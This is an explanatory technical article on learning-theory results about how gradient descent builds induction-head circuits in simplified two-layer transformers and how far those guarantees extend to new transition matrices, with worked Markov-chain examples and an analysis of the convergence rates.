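# What training-dynamics proofs about induction heads guarantee on out-of-distribution data

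## What is an induction head, and what would a guarantee on new data have to say?

An induction head is a small circuit that forms inside transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. If B followed A earlier in a sequence, the circuit raises the predicted probability of B when A appears again. One layer stores, at each position, a copy of the symbol just before it. A later layer uses those copies to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copy what came next. The rule doesn't depend on which symbols A and B are, so one might expect it to keep working on sequences quite unlike those in training. Since 2024, several groups have proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, builds the circuit in simplified two-layer transformers, and some of their theorems extend to data from a different source. How far they extend depends on how the new data differs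 and on how much of the network training could change.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, found induction heads while taking apart very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In their hardest test, the heads still worked on a string of random symbols repeated three times, where knowing which word tends to follow which is useless. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed in a narrow window early on, just as the models became much better at using a long context. They hypothesized that such heads account for most in-context learning, meaning adaptation to the material in the prompt with no change to the weights, though for large models they rated their evidence as only medium and correlational. They also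 wrote that the heads can "in some sense work out of distribution", provided the statistics early in the context represent those that come later. The later theorems try to make that remark exact.

### The two-layer mechanism

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, s_1 to s_T, each from a vocabulary of S symbols. The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, whose S entries are all 0 except for a 1 at that token's index. Positions can have one-hot vectors too.

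An attention layer moves information between positions. For a given position i, it computes a score for every position j, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight on j is exp(score of j) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The output at i is the weighted average of the vectors at all positions. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, which makes the weight zero. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, stack two such layers. Each of their layers appends its output to the vector already at that position, whereas an ordinary transformer adds it, but they show that the two designs are equivalent.

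Suppose the input is the sequence [A B … A]. In the first layer, attention scores depend only on position, and each position gives a high score only to the one directly before it. Position 2 therefore puts nearly all its weight on position 1, so its vector now contains both its own token, B, and a copy of the previous token, A. The same happens at the other positions. The second layer compares the last position's token, A, with the previous token stored at each position. Position 2 matches, so the weight goes there, and the layer copies out that position's token, B, as the prediction.

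The order of operations explains the need for two layers. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A have no information in common at the start, and something has to carry A's identity over to B before any comparison can find it. (A single layer can do the task only at exponentially larger size, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved.)

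### From copying to counting

Definitions of an induction head differ when A has appeared several times with different tokens after it. Sanford and colleagues define the correct output as the token after the most recent A. The papers on training dynamics mostly use random sequences, where one past occurrence of A is weak evidence of what comes next, and the circuit averages over all past occurrences.

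Suppose the second layer gives a score of β to every position whose stored predecessor matches the current token, and 0 to the rest. A matching position then gets e^β times the weight of a non-matching one. As β grows, the weight spreads equally over the matches and vanishes elsewhere. An average of one-hot vectors is simply a list of frequencies, so the output becomes

π̂(s' | s_T) = (times s' came directly after s_T) / (times any token came directly after s_T).

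This is the count-based estimator. In the sequence A B A C A B B A B A, the current token is the final A. Earlier copies of A are at positions 1, 3, 5 and 8, and the tokens that follow them are B, C, B and B. The estimator therefore gives B a probability of 3/4, C a probability of 1/4 and A zero. With a finite β, non-matching positions also get some weight, as the table shows. The table's last row is the estimate that is best on average if all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) derives it as (count + 1)/(N + S), where N is the number of past transitions out of the current token.

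| Prediction after A B A C A B B A B A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (plain symbol frequencies) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| β = 3 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| β → ∞ (count-based estimator) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Bayes estimate, uniform prior | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

A guarantee has to control two separate errors here. One is the leak, which occurs because the trained circuit only approximates the estimator. The other is sampling error, which remains even with a perfect circuit. If B and C were equally likely after A, four observations would still give B a share of 3/4 or more in 5 cases out of 16. If A had never occurred before, the fraction would be 0/0 and there would be no data to estimate from. The usual remedies are long sequences and a lower limit on every transition probability, and the theorems assume both.

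### The training task

To study how the circuit forms, Edelman et al. and Nichani et al. train transformers on Markov chains, in which the distribution of each token depends only on the token before it. The transition matrix π(s'|s) gives these probabilities. For each training sequence, they draw a new π from a fixed distribution, the prior over chains, then generate the sequence from π and train the model to predict what comes next. For their proofs, Nichani et al. also replace the last token of the input with a uniformly random one, so that every symbol serves as the query equally often.

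The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true next token. Gradient descent lowers it in steps, replacing the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit in which η shrinks to zero and the weights follow a smooth curve. Nichani and colleagues analyse discrete steps, while Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) analyse gradient flow in *Unveiling Induction Heads*. Both use the population loss, an average over every matrix and sequence the data source could produce, as if training data were unlimited.

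Under these rules a memorised table doesn't help, because the next sequence follows a different one. Suppose there are three symbols, the rows of π are uniformly random, and so is the last token. A model that used only that last token could do no better than assign each symbol a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. A model given π exactly would have an average loss of about 0.83. A model can close this gap only by inferring π from the sequence. Overall symbol frequencies close part of it, and the transformers of Edelman and colleagues went through a stage of relying on them, but closing the rest requires counts of adjacent pairs.

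The argument holds only if training draws on a practically unlimited number of transition matrices. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained models on fixed sets of 1 to 10,000 chains. With few chains, the larger models memorised the transition probabilities, spread their attention uniformly over the context, and failed on new chains. With many chains and a large enough model, the induction-head pattern appeared.

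### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A representation claim is that some setting of a transformer's weights implements the count-based estimator. Edelman et al. and Nichani et al. both prove such a claim by writing down the weights and letting the attention scores grow without limit, so the proof does not depend on training.

A training claim is about where gradient descent ends up from a stated starting point. For example, Nichani and colleagues prove in their main theorem that after training, the loss is within a small margin of the minimum and the first layer puts almost all its weight on the correct earlier position. The margin shrinks as sequences get longer.

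A transfer claim describes how the trained weights behave on data from another source. Nichani and colleagues state theirs in a separate theorem, which covers transition matrices that need not resemble typical draws from the prior.

Proving one claim does not establish the next, and the gap between representation and training can be wide. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, that computes the count-based estimator when each token depends on the previous k tokens, for any k. The paper notes that nothing in the construction guarantees that gradient descent would find it. Its convergence theorem covers only k = 1, in a reduced model that holds most of the components at near-ideal values.

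### Why the algorithm matters more than the loss

A low training loss does not guarantee transfer to new data, because the loss is an average over the training distribution. Two models with the same loss can disagree on inputs that have zero probability under that distribution. This happens in practice. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task that a model can solve perfectly in training by attending to a fixed position, without matching content. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a transformer trained on an intermediate number of chains could first generalise to unseen chains and later stop doing so, while its training loss kept falling.

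Once a proof shows that the trained model computes something close to the count-based estimator on any input, the remaining question is how accurate pair counts are on the new sequences. This is an ordinary statistics problem that doesn't involve the training data. The estimator does not depend on the prior over chains, so one can hope for a bound that holds even for transition matrices the prior would hardly ever produce. Knowing the algorithm also lets us predict failures. A circuit that matches on the previous token will predict poorly if the new data depend on the token two places back, however low its training loss.

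Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules equally well: equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training data. On strings where the rules disagree, the models fell into distinct groups, and their attention patterns on familiar data usually predicted which rule they would follow. But a few one-layer models judged strings by their first symbol, and did so only on the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this heuristic is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar inputs. So finding an induction head in a network doesn't establish how the network will behave on new data, because other parts may take over. The theorems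 avoid this problem by using models so small that the proof accounts for every trainable weight, but for the same reason their conclusions may not carry over to larger networks.

### Five ways for data to be new

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) data comes from a source other than the training source, so the term is vague unless one specifies how the two sources differ. Under the population loss, every training sequence has a freshly drawn transition matrix, so a sequence with a new matrix from the same prior is ordinary test data. Five kinds of change come up in the literature on induction heads.

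- Transition probabilities: Lepage and colleagues train on chains where each state has only a few likely successors and test on chains with more even probabilities.
- Length: a model trains on sequences of 100 tokens and then has to predict the next token after 1,000.
- Dependency pattern: in training each token depends on the one directly before it, and in the test on the one two places back.
- Trigger spacing: in the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, a special trigger token appears twice, after equal stretches of filler in training and unequal ones in the test.
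- Vocabulary: a model trains on chains with 30 states and meets a chain with 40, ten of which have no learned vector.

A guarantee for one of these may not hold for another. The count-based estimator works for any transition probabilities as long as the current token has occurred often enough, but a first layer that stores a separate set of scores for each position has no trained scores for position 1,000 if training covered only the first 100 positions.

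The papers also measure success differently. Nichani and colleagues bound the largest error in any predicted probability, with probability at least 0.99 over the random test sequence. Kawata and colleagues require the correct token to be the most probable one for every pair of filler lengths that fits in the context. A model could rank the correct token first even if its probabilities were badly wrong, and small errors in the probabilities could still put two nearly tied tokens in the wrong order.

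## How does gradient descent build the two-layer circuit in the proofs?

Neither half of an induction head is useful alone, because copying the previous token lowers the loss only if the second layer matches on the copies, and the second layer has nothing to match until the copies exist. Nichani and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the second layer with a very weak preference for matches. This gives the first layer a gradient, which measures how strongly each token depends on each earlier position.

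### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford and colleagues derive their lower bound from a communication problem called INDEX. Alice holds a string of k bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob holds a position in the string. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his position. Since Alice doesn't know Bob's position, her message must have at least k bits.

Suppose a one-layer transformer could solve the induction task. Alice and Bob write down the sequence e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?, where Alice supplies the f's and Bob supplies the rest. Bob sets the e at his own position to "?" and every other e to 0. The correct prediction after the final "?" is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants. To compute it, Bob needs the attention output at the last position. That output is a weighted average over all tokens, so it splits into a part from Alice's tokens and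 a part from his own. For each attention head, Alice sends the weighted average over her tokens and the logarithm of their total weight, and Bob combines these with his part. With h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits per number, her message has on the order of hmp bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length, n = 2k + 1. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and about log n bits of precision. Alice's method doesn't work with two layers because after the first layer the vector at f_i can also contain e_i, so the attention output no longer splits into her part and Bob's.

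The symbol "?" occurs only once before the end, so copying the latest match and averaging over all matches give the same answer. The bound therefore also covers the count-based estimator. However, it is a worst-case result about models that are right on every input, and it restricts only the product of the three quantities. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type do not show that a given number of heads must fail whatever the dimension and precision. For random Markov chains, the evidence is experimental. The one-layer transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained never reached the pair-count solution.

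### The task and the reduced model

Nichani and colleagues use a task more general than a Markov chain. A dependency graph gives each position at most one parent, which must come earlier in the sequence, so the graph is a collection of trees. Positions without a parent are roots. Only π changes from one sequence to the next. The graph stays the same, and the model has to learn it.

Each root token comes from the stationary distribution μ, which gives the long-run frequency of each symbol under π. Every other token comes from π(·|s), where s is its parent's token. As before, the last input token is uniformly random. In a Markov chain, the parent of position i is position i − 1. In another of the paper's examples, the parent of each even position is the odd position before it, so the sequence is a list of input–output pairs.

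Before proving anything, Nichani and colleagues trained every weight of a two-layer model on this task, with S = 10 symbols and T = 20 positions. Only three blocks of weights became large. One sets the first layer's attention between positions, another compares the current token with the stored copies, and the last reads out the tokens that the second layer attends to. For the proof they set the read-out block to the identity and everything else to zero, apart from the two attention blocks. That leaves a T×T matrix A(1) for positions and an S×S matrix A(2) for tokens. At the size of the experiment, the full model has 5,700 weights, and this reduced model trains 310 that affect the output. Its prediction is

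f(s_1, …, s_T) = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(A(1)) X A(2)ᵀ x_T ).

Each row of X is the one-hot vector of a token, and x_T is the vector of the last token. The inner softmax, with its causal mask, gives each position a weighted average of the tokens up to that point. A(2) scores these averages against x_T, the outer softmax turns the scores into weights, and Xᵀ adds up the weights for each symbol.

Training starts with A(1) at zero, so the first layer attends evenly to all earlier positions. A(2) starts at β_0 times the identity, where β_0 is at most of order T^(−3/2) for a Markov chain. If β_0 were zero, the second layer would not use the copies and the gradient on A(1) would vanish. Gradient descent trains only A(1) in stage one and only A(2) in stage two. A small constant ε inside each logarithm keeps the loss finite, because the model assigns zero probability to symbols missing from the sequence.

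### What Theorem 1 assumes and guarantees

The proof places four conditions on the prior, with a single constant γ > 0 setting how strong they are.

- Probability floor: every π(s'|s) is above γ/S. A chain with this property forgets its past quickly, so a long sequence contains many nearly independent samples.
- Non-degeneracy: the squared distances between the rows of π and μ add up to at least γ²/S. If every row equalled μ, tokens would be independent of their parents and there would be nothing to find.
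- Permutation symmetry: relabelling the symbols leaves the prior unchanged.
- Constant mean: averaged over the prior, every transition probability equals 1/S.

At least a fraction γ of the positions must also have a parent. The prior with uniformly random rows narrowly fails the first condition because it can produce probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Nichani and colleagues note that, for a suitable γ, a draw from this prior satisfies the requirements with probability 0.99.

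Sequence length enters through the effective length T_eff, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves in any one tree. A leaf is a position that is no other position's parent. A Markov chain has one leaf, so T_eff = T. If every later token had the first token as its parent, T_eff would be about 1 however long the sequence was. Those tokens would all come from the same row of π, so the sequence would contain almost no information about the other rows.

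Theorem 1 applies when T_eff is larger than some polynomial in 1/γ and S. For suitable step sizes, stage lengths and ε, the trained model then satisfies

L − L_min ≤ C · log T / T_eff^(cγ),

and each position that has a parent puts a weight of at least 1 − O(1/T) on it. Here L_min is the average loss of a predictor that knows π exactly, c is a universal constant, and C depends polynomially on 1/γ and S. A companion theorem bounds the errors on unfamiliar transition matrices at the same rate.

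The bound shrinks very slowly as sequences get longer. In the proof, the exponent cγ is γ/24, and the floor keeps γ below 1, so even ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes a sequence more than 2^24 (about 17 million) times as long. The theorem is best read as a statement about the limit of long sequences, since trained models do much better than the bound. When Nichani and colleagues trained the full model on 20 random graphs with only 20 positions and 3 symbols, the average weight on the true parent was 0.84.

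### Stage one: how the first layer finds the parent

With β_0 tiny, the second layer's attention is almost uniform, and the model predicts little more than the symbol frequencies in the sequence. Now shift a little of position i's attention toward an earlier position j. Position i then stores more of the token s_j. Whenever the final token equals s_j, position i gets slightly more weight in the second layer, and the predicted probability of s_i goes up. This lowers the loss if s_i is more likely after s_j than it is in general, that is, if π(s_i|s_j) is larger than μ(s_i). Averaged over all sequences, the benefit is

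g_ij = E[ Σ_{s,s'} (π(s'|s) / μ(s')) · P(s_j = s, s_i = s') ] − 1,

where the expectation is over the prior. The gradient on row i of A(1) is −(β_0/ST) · J · (g_i + error). J is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax. The error is of order 1/√T_eff, and it arises mainly because the symbol frequencies in a finite sequence differ from μ.

If j is the true parent of i, the joint probability in this formula is μ(s)π(s'|s), and the signal becomes

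g_i,p(i) = E[ Σ_{s,s'} μ(s) π(s'|s)² / μ(s') ] − 1.

This is the χ² mutual information between a token and its parent. For two random variables Y and Z, it is the sum of P(y,z)²/(P(y)P(z)) over all pairs of values, minus 1. It is zero when Y and Z are independent and grows as each better predicts the other.

For any other earlier position j, the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² bounds g_ij above by the average of two mutual informations, one between s_i and its parent and one between s_i and s_j. The data processing inequality states that if one variable affects another only through a third, the outer two cannot share more information than either shares with the one in between. Any dependence between s_j and s_i passes through the parent of i, so s_j shares less information with s_i than the parent does. The average, and therefore g_ij, is smaller than the parent's signal.

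The probability floor and non-degeneracy guarantee that the parent's signal exceeds every other signal by at least γ³/(2S). When T_eff is large enough that the error is smaller than this gap, the parent has the strongest signal in every row.

The softmax then amplifies the lead. The score of position j changes in proportion to a_j(g_ij − ḡ_i), where a_j is the current weight on j and ḡ_i is the weighted average of the signals in the row. Scores with an above-average signal go up, and the parent's signal is always above average until the parent holds all the weight. Stage one takes on the order of T² log T/(η_1β_0) steps, where η_1 is the step size. At a root the signal is zero for every j, so most roots keep attending almost evenly. In effect, gradient descent carries out a special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm, a 1968 method that recovers a tree by linking the variables with the highest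 mutual information.

The remaining competitor is position i itself, since a position can also attend to itself. Setting j = i in the formula gives g_ii = E[Σ_s π(s|s)] − 1. No data processing argument applies here, because a token is perfectly informative about itself. But under the constant-mean condition, each of the S diagonal entries has mean 1/S, so their expected sum is 1 and g_ii is exactly zero.

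### A two-state example

One prior that meets all four conditions uses two symbols, A and B. In half of the chains the next token repeats the current one with probability 0.8, and in the other half with probability 0.2. The smallest transition probability is 0.2, so the floor holds for any γ below 0.4. Both transition matrices have the stationary distribution (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distances of each matrix's two rows from it add up to 0.36, well above the required γ²/2, which is less than 0.08. Swapping A and B changes neither matrix. The average probability of repeating is 0.5, which is 1/S.

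Each matrix has a second eigenvalue, λ, equal to twice the probability of repeating minus 1. So λ is 0.6 in the first kind of chain and −0.6 in the other. Two tokens k positions apart are equal with probability (1 + λ^k)/2, and putting this into the formula for g gives

g(lag k) = ½[(1 + λ)(1 + λ^k) + (1 − λ)(1 − λ^k)] − 1 = λ^(k+1).

The signal that drives training is the average over the two kinds of chain.

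| Lag k | λ = 0.6 | λ = −0.6 | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1 (the parent) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The signal at lag 2 is zero even though tokens two apart are correlated in both kinds of chain. A first layer that looked two back would lead the model to estimate two-step transitions, and in both kinds of chain a token equals the one two places earlier with probability 0.68. That is a fair guess when the true probability of repeating is 0.8 and a bad one when it is 0.2, so the gain and harm cancel. At lag 3 the estimates are 0.61 and 0.39, both on the correct side of 0.5, so the signal is positive but weaker than at lag 1.

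At position 20, while attention is still spread evenly, the average signal in the row is only about 0.03, so the scores at lags 1 and 3 both rise. Once lag 1 holds roughly a third of the weight, the average passes 0.13 and the score at lag 3 starts to fall. The parent's lead of 0.23 is much larger than the proof's general guarantee, which is 0.016 for γ close to 0.4.

A small change to the prior shows what the constant-mean condition does. If the probability of repeating were 0.9 in half of the chains and 0.7 in the rest, λ would be 0.8 or 0.4. The parent's signal would be the mean of λ², or 0.40, but the signal at lag 0 would be the mean of λ, or 0.60, so stage one would teach each position to attend to itself. The second layer would then match the current token with earlier copies of the same token, and the model would predict a repeat. That prediction is often correct under this prior,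 but the circuit isn't an induction head, and the model would do badly on a chain that usually switches.

### Stage two: how the match sharpens

After stage one, the first layer stores parents almost perfectly, but the second layer barely uses them because A(2) is still close to zero. By permutation symmetry, no symbol differs from any other on average, so the gradient on A(2) has one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else. Adding the same constant to every score does not affect a softmax, so the only change that matters is in a single number, the attention sharpness β, which is the extra score for a match.

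Nichani and colleagues show that the rate at which the loss falls as β increases is close to another measure of dependence between tokens and their parents, from the same family as the χ² measure. This rate is positive whenever the tokens depend on their parents, so each step increases β. But the rate shrinks as β grows. Their lower bound on it shrinks like e^(−2β), while their bound on the sampling error is of order e^β/T_eff^(1/4), up to logarithms. The two bounds are equal when e^β is about T_eff^(1/12), and β is guaranteed to keep rising until then. The proof ends stage two at that point, with β of order log T_eff. The theorem doesn't cover further training.

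These bounds are again far from practical sizes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, T_eff^(1/12) is 1.8 at an effective length of 1,000, so a matching token would get less than twice the weight of a non-matching one. Reaching β = 3, where matches get 20 times the weight, would require an effective length of about 4 × 10^15.

The final value of β determines how much weight leaks to positions that do not match. Most of the leak comes from roots. A root has no parent to store, so it stores an average of the tokens so far. Its score is roughly β times the frequency of the current symbol, while an ordinary non-match scores zero. To cover graphs with many roots, Nichani and colleagues bound the leak by a multiple of e^(−βγ/2), and substituting the final β gives the exponent γ/24. In a plain Markov chain hardly any positions are roots, and by the same calculation the leak is only of order e^(−β).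 Part of the slow rate therefore comes from allowing general trees.

### Two earlier analyses

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which most characters follow transition probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text, the same in every sequence. The exceptions are a few trigger characters. Each sequence picks an output character for each trigger, and the trigger is always followed by that output. On repeated triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the output with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied, against about 55% for one layer. For the theory, they froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and argued that three gradient steps on the population loss can build the circuit. The steps train the output matrix, then the second layer's attention, then the first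 layer's attention. The output matrix can be learned first, while attention is still uniform, because the right answer is sure to be somewhere in the context. Their theorem is informal. Nichani and colleagues call the argument heuristic and add that it needs a vocabulary much larger than the context length, whereas their own proof assumes the reverse. In Bietti and colleagues' transfer tests, models trained with uniformly random outputs coped well with a different output distribution, but models trained with outputs typical of Shakespeare's text lost accuracy on unfamiliar outputs.

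Edelman and colleagues analysed two-state Markov chains using a model with no softmax. It has one weight for each lag in the first layer and a small matrix for matching tokens in the second. Starting from constant weights, one gradient step already pushes the matching matrix toward its diagonal, by a factor of about four. That step does not usefully train the lag weights, which mostly favour the current token. The lag 1 weight becomes the largest only after a second step. To prove that two steps reach the full solution, Edelman and colleagues had to replace the random transition matrices in the second step's data with specially chosen informative ones. They also predict that odd lags grow more than even ones, by amounts tied to the moments of λ. The table above shows this pattern. For their uniformly random two-state chains, the same formula gives signals of 1/6, 0 and 1/15 at lags 1, 2 and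 3. They saw the odd lags rise in real two-layer transformers as well, shortly before the induction head formed.

In both of these analyses, the second layer learns first. Nichani and colleagues instead train the first layer before the second. This works because their starting point, β_0 times the identity, already contains a weak version of the matching rule that the second layer would otherwise have to learn.

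## Is the trained circuit proved to work on transition probabilities it never saw?

Yes, as long as none of the new probabilities is too small and nothing else about the data changes. Nichani and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2. Take the model that the training procedure of Theorem 1 produces, and let π̃ be any transition matrix whose entries are all at least γ/S. If π̃ generates the test sequence, then with probability at least 0.99 over that sequence,

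max over s' of |f(s_1, …, s_T)_s' − π̃(s' | s_T)| ≤ C · log T / T_eff^(cγ).

The left side is the largest error in any predicted probability. The constants c and C are the same kind as in Theorem 1. Nichani and colleagues remark that the test matrix π̃ need not be close to a typical draw from the prior. It has to meet only one of the four conditions on the training prior, the probability floor. It can treat some symbols quite differently from others. Its rows can even be identical, in which case tokens are independent of their parents and the correct prediction is the symbol frequencies.

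Everything else stays as it was in training, including the sequence length T, the alphabet and the dependency graph. Tokens without a parent come from the stationary distribution of π̃, so the sequence doesn't start in a rare state. The last token is again uniformly random, but this matters less than it seems because the proof bounds the error for all S possible last tokens at once, and only one position in T would change if the last token continued the chain instead.

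### Why the prior drops out of the bound

After training, the first layer's attention to parents and the sharpness β are fixed, and neither changes when π̃ replaces the training matrices. For a long Markov chain, one can put the long-run frequencies of π̃ into the formula, and the prediction after a token s becomes

(1 − w) · π̃(s'|s) + w · μ(s'), with w = 1 / (1 + (e^β − 1) μ(s)),

where μ is the stationary distribution of π̃. The model mixes the true transition probabilities with plain symbol frequencies, and w is the share that leaks. The prior over chains does not appear. The test matrix affects w only through μ(s), the frequency of the current token, and the floor keeps that frequency at γ/S or more. With two symbols, γ = 0.4 and e^β = 100, w is below 5% for every matrix that the theorem covers.

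In a finite sequence the pair counts also deviate from their long-run values. The appendix bounds the mean squared error for one fixed matrix by a constant times

(1 + β²) log T / √T_eff + e^(−βγ).

The first term covers the sampling error and the second covers the leak, including the extra leak from roots. This calculation uses no property of the matrix except the floor.

Markov's inequality turns the bound on the mean into one that holds for most sequences. A non-negative quantity exceeds 100S² times its mean with probability at most 1/(100S²). There are S² pairs of a current and a next token, so the probability that the squared error for any pair exceeds 100S² times its mean is at most 0.01. With probability at least 0.99, the largest error is therefore at most 10S times the square root of the bound above. (The printed proof omits the square root at this step, which changes only the constant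 c.) Because Markov's inequality uses only the mean, the bound grows quickly with the required confidence. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes it ten times larger.

Some analyses of one-layer attention bound the error on new data differently, using a fixed teacher model to label the training data and proving that the trained weights approach the teacher's. On any new input of bounded size, the two models' outputs then differ by at most a constant times the distance between their weights. The test sequence doesn't have to contain evidence about the rule, because the rule is the same as in training. An induction head has to infer a new rule from each sequence, so learning the right weights removes only part of its error, and the rest depends on how much evidence the sequence contains.

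### How new is a new matrix?

Whether Theorem 2 describes a distribution shift depends on the prior. If the prior draws uniformly random rows and rejects any matrix with an entry below the floor, the theorem involves little extrapolation. Nearly every matrix it covers could have appeared in training, except those with almost identical rows, which the non-degeneracy condition excludes. The theorem still adds to Theorem 1, which bounds only an average. A model with an excess loss of 1 on one matrix in a thousand, and none on the others, would have an average excess loss of only 0.001. Theorem 2 rules this out by giving every matrix it covers the same bound.

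Experimental papers use "out-of-distribution" more freely. Gibson and colleagues apply it to a new matrix drawn from the same Dirichlet distribution as the training matrices. (Dirichlet distributions are a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities, which includes uniformly random rows.) *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) does the same. The label makes sense in their setting because they train on a fixed set of chains instead of the population loss, so a newly drawn chain is outside that set.

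The two-symbol prior from the previous section is a better test of the theorem because training includes only two matrices, with repeat probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The theorem covers every matrix whose two repeat probabilities lie strictly between these values, so nearly all the matrices it covers are new.

Suppose that at test time A repeats with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.55. The long-run frequencies are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, whereas both were 0.5 in training. With e^β = 100, the leak after an A is w = 1/60.4, and the long-run predicted probability that A repeats is 0.698 instead of 0.7. After a B, w is 1/40.6, and the predicted probability that B repeats is 0.546 instead of 0.55. Both predictions err toward the symbol frequencies. The error is larger after B because B is rarer and its transition probabilities are further from those frequencies.

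A Bayesian who knows the prior would be the ideal predictor on the training data but would do much worse here. On the training chains, the Bayesian only has to work out which of the two matrices is in use. After 20 transitions of the first kind of chain, typically 16 repeats and 4 switches, the odds in favour of the right matrix are 4^12, or about 17 million to one. Counting pairs can't match this on the training chains. But in the test chain, 64% of transitions are repeats, so the Bayesian would settle on the first matrix and predict a repeat with probability 0.8 after either symbol. The errors in that probability would be 0.1 and 0.25, and would not shrink with longer sequences.

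In the limit of long sequences, both predictors reach the minimum training loss, so the loss alone cannot explain why the trained model transfers. It transfers in large part because the reduced model is more constrained than a full transformer. The reduced model can output only weighted averages of the tokens in the sequence, and it has no direct way to store two candidate matrices and choose between them.

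### What the floor is for

The proof uses the floor in three ways. The floor keeps every symbol frequent enough that the current token has many earlier occurrences to count. It also makes the correlation between two tokens d steps apart shrink at least as fast as (1 − γ/S)^d, so T tokens are equivalent to roughly γT/S independent samples. Finally, it prevents any one symbol from dominating the sequence, which would let the roots receive too much of the second layer's attention.

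Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Take a chain of 1,000 tokens in which A is followed by B with probability 0.001 and B is followed by A with probability 0.5. In about 37% of sequences, B doesn't occur before the last position. The last token is uniformly random and therefore B half the time, so in about 18% of test sequences the model has to predict what follows B without having seen an example. It finds no matches, attends almost evenly and predicts A with near certainty, when the true probability is 0.5. The theorem allows large errors in only 1% of sequences. No other way of counting would help, because these sequences contain no information about what follows B.

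The training conditions and the test condition use the same γ. A prior that meets the training conditions for one value of γ also meets them for any smaller value, so choosing a smaller γ extends the guarantee to more extreme matrices. However, a smaller γ also makes the exponent cγ smaller and the minimum sequence longer.

This trade gets worse quickly as the alphabet size S grows. If all rows are uniformly random, the share of matrices above the floor is (1 − γ)^(S(S−1)). With γ = 0.4, that is 36% for two symbols and about 10^(−20) for ten. To cover 99% of matrices with ten symbols, γ would have to be about 0.0001.

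The paper's experiments included transition probabilities far below any useful lower bound. For graphs with one parent per token, they used ten symbols and drew each row of transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. This makes the rows very uneven, with about half of all transition probabilities less than 0.001. The two-layer circuit still formed, which suggests that training can succeed under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

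### Deterministic maps

One of the examples that Nichani and colleagues use to motivate their task, a list of input–output pairs, violates the floor. In each sequence, a new function F maps each input to its output. As a transition matrix, F has a 1 in each row, at the position of the output, and zeros everywhere else, which are below γ/S for every positive γ.

Functions also conflict with an earlier assumption, that every chain in the prior can get from any symbol to any other and has no fixed period. A function that can get from any symbol to any other must cycle through them all, so it has a fixed period. Neither theorem covers functions, then, in training or in the test. Nichani and colleagues used random transition probabilities when they trained a model on this pairing pattern.

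Yet functions are easy for an induction head if the input has occurred before, because the output isn't random and one earlier pair with the same input is enough to determine it. In the repeating string 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, ..., one position in three matches the current token, and all the matching positions hold the correct next symbol. With e^β = 100, the model would give that symbol a probability of 100/102, or about 0.98.

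*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes an experiment with exactly this string, which a Dirichlet prior would hardly ever produce. At one stage of training, the models inferred transition probabilities from pairs in the context and continued the pattern correctly. With further training on the same fixed set of chains, they instead picked the training chain that best fitted the context and generated from it, and accuracy fell. The Bayesian fails in the same way in the two-symbol example. The experiment shows that a transformer can handle a matrix below the floor even without a guarantee, and can later lose that ability.

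### What the rate amounts to

Theorem 2 leaves the constants C and c unspecified, so it gives no numerical bound for any particular sequence length. If we set C to 1 for a rough estimate, then at T = 10,000 the bound is 0.09 when cγ = 0.5, which would be informative. When cγ = 0.1, the bound is 3.7, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The exponent in the proof, γ/24, is even smaller. Even with γ at its upper limit of 1, the bound is 6.3 at T = 10,000 tokens. It grows until T reaches about 26 billion, because the logarithm at first grows faster than the power of T. It drops below 1 only when T exceeds 10^49.

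This is partly due to how the theorem is stated. The underlying calculation gives a smaller bound, (log² T / T_eff)^(γ/24). With γ = 1, this bound is 0.82 for 10,000 tokens, just below the point where it would guarantee nothing, and it reaches 0.1 at about 4 × 10^27 tokens.

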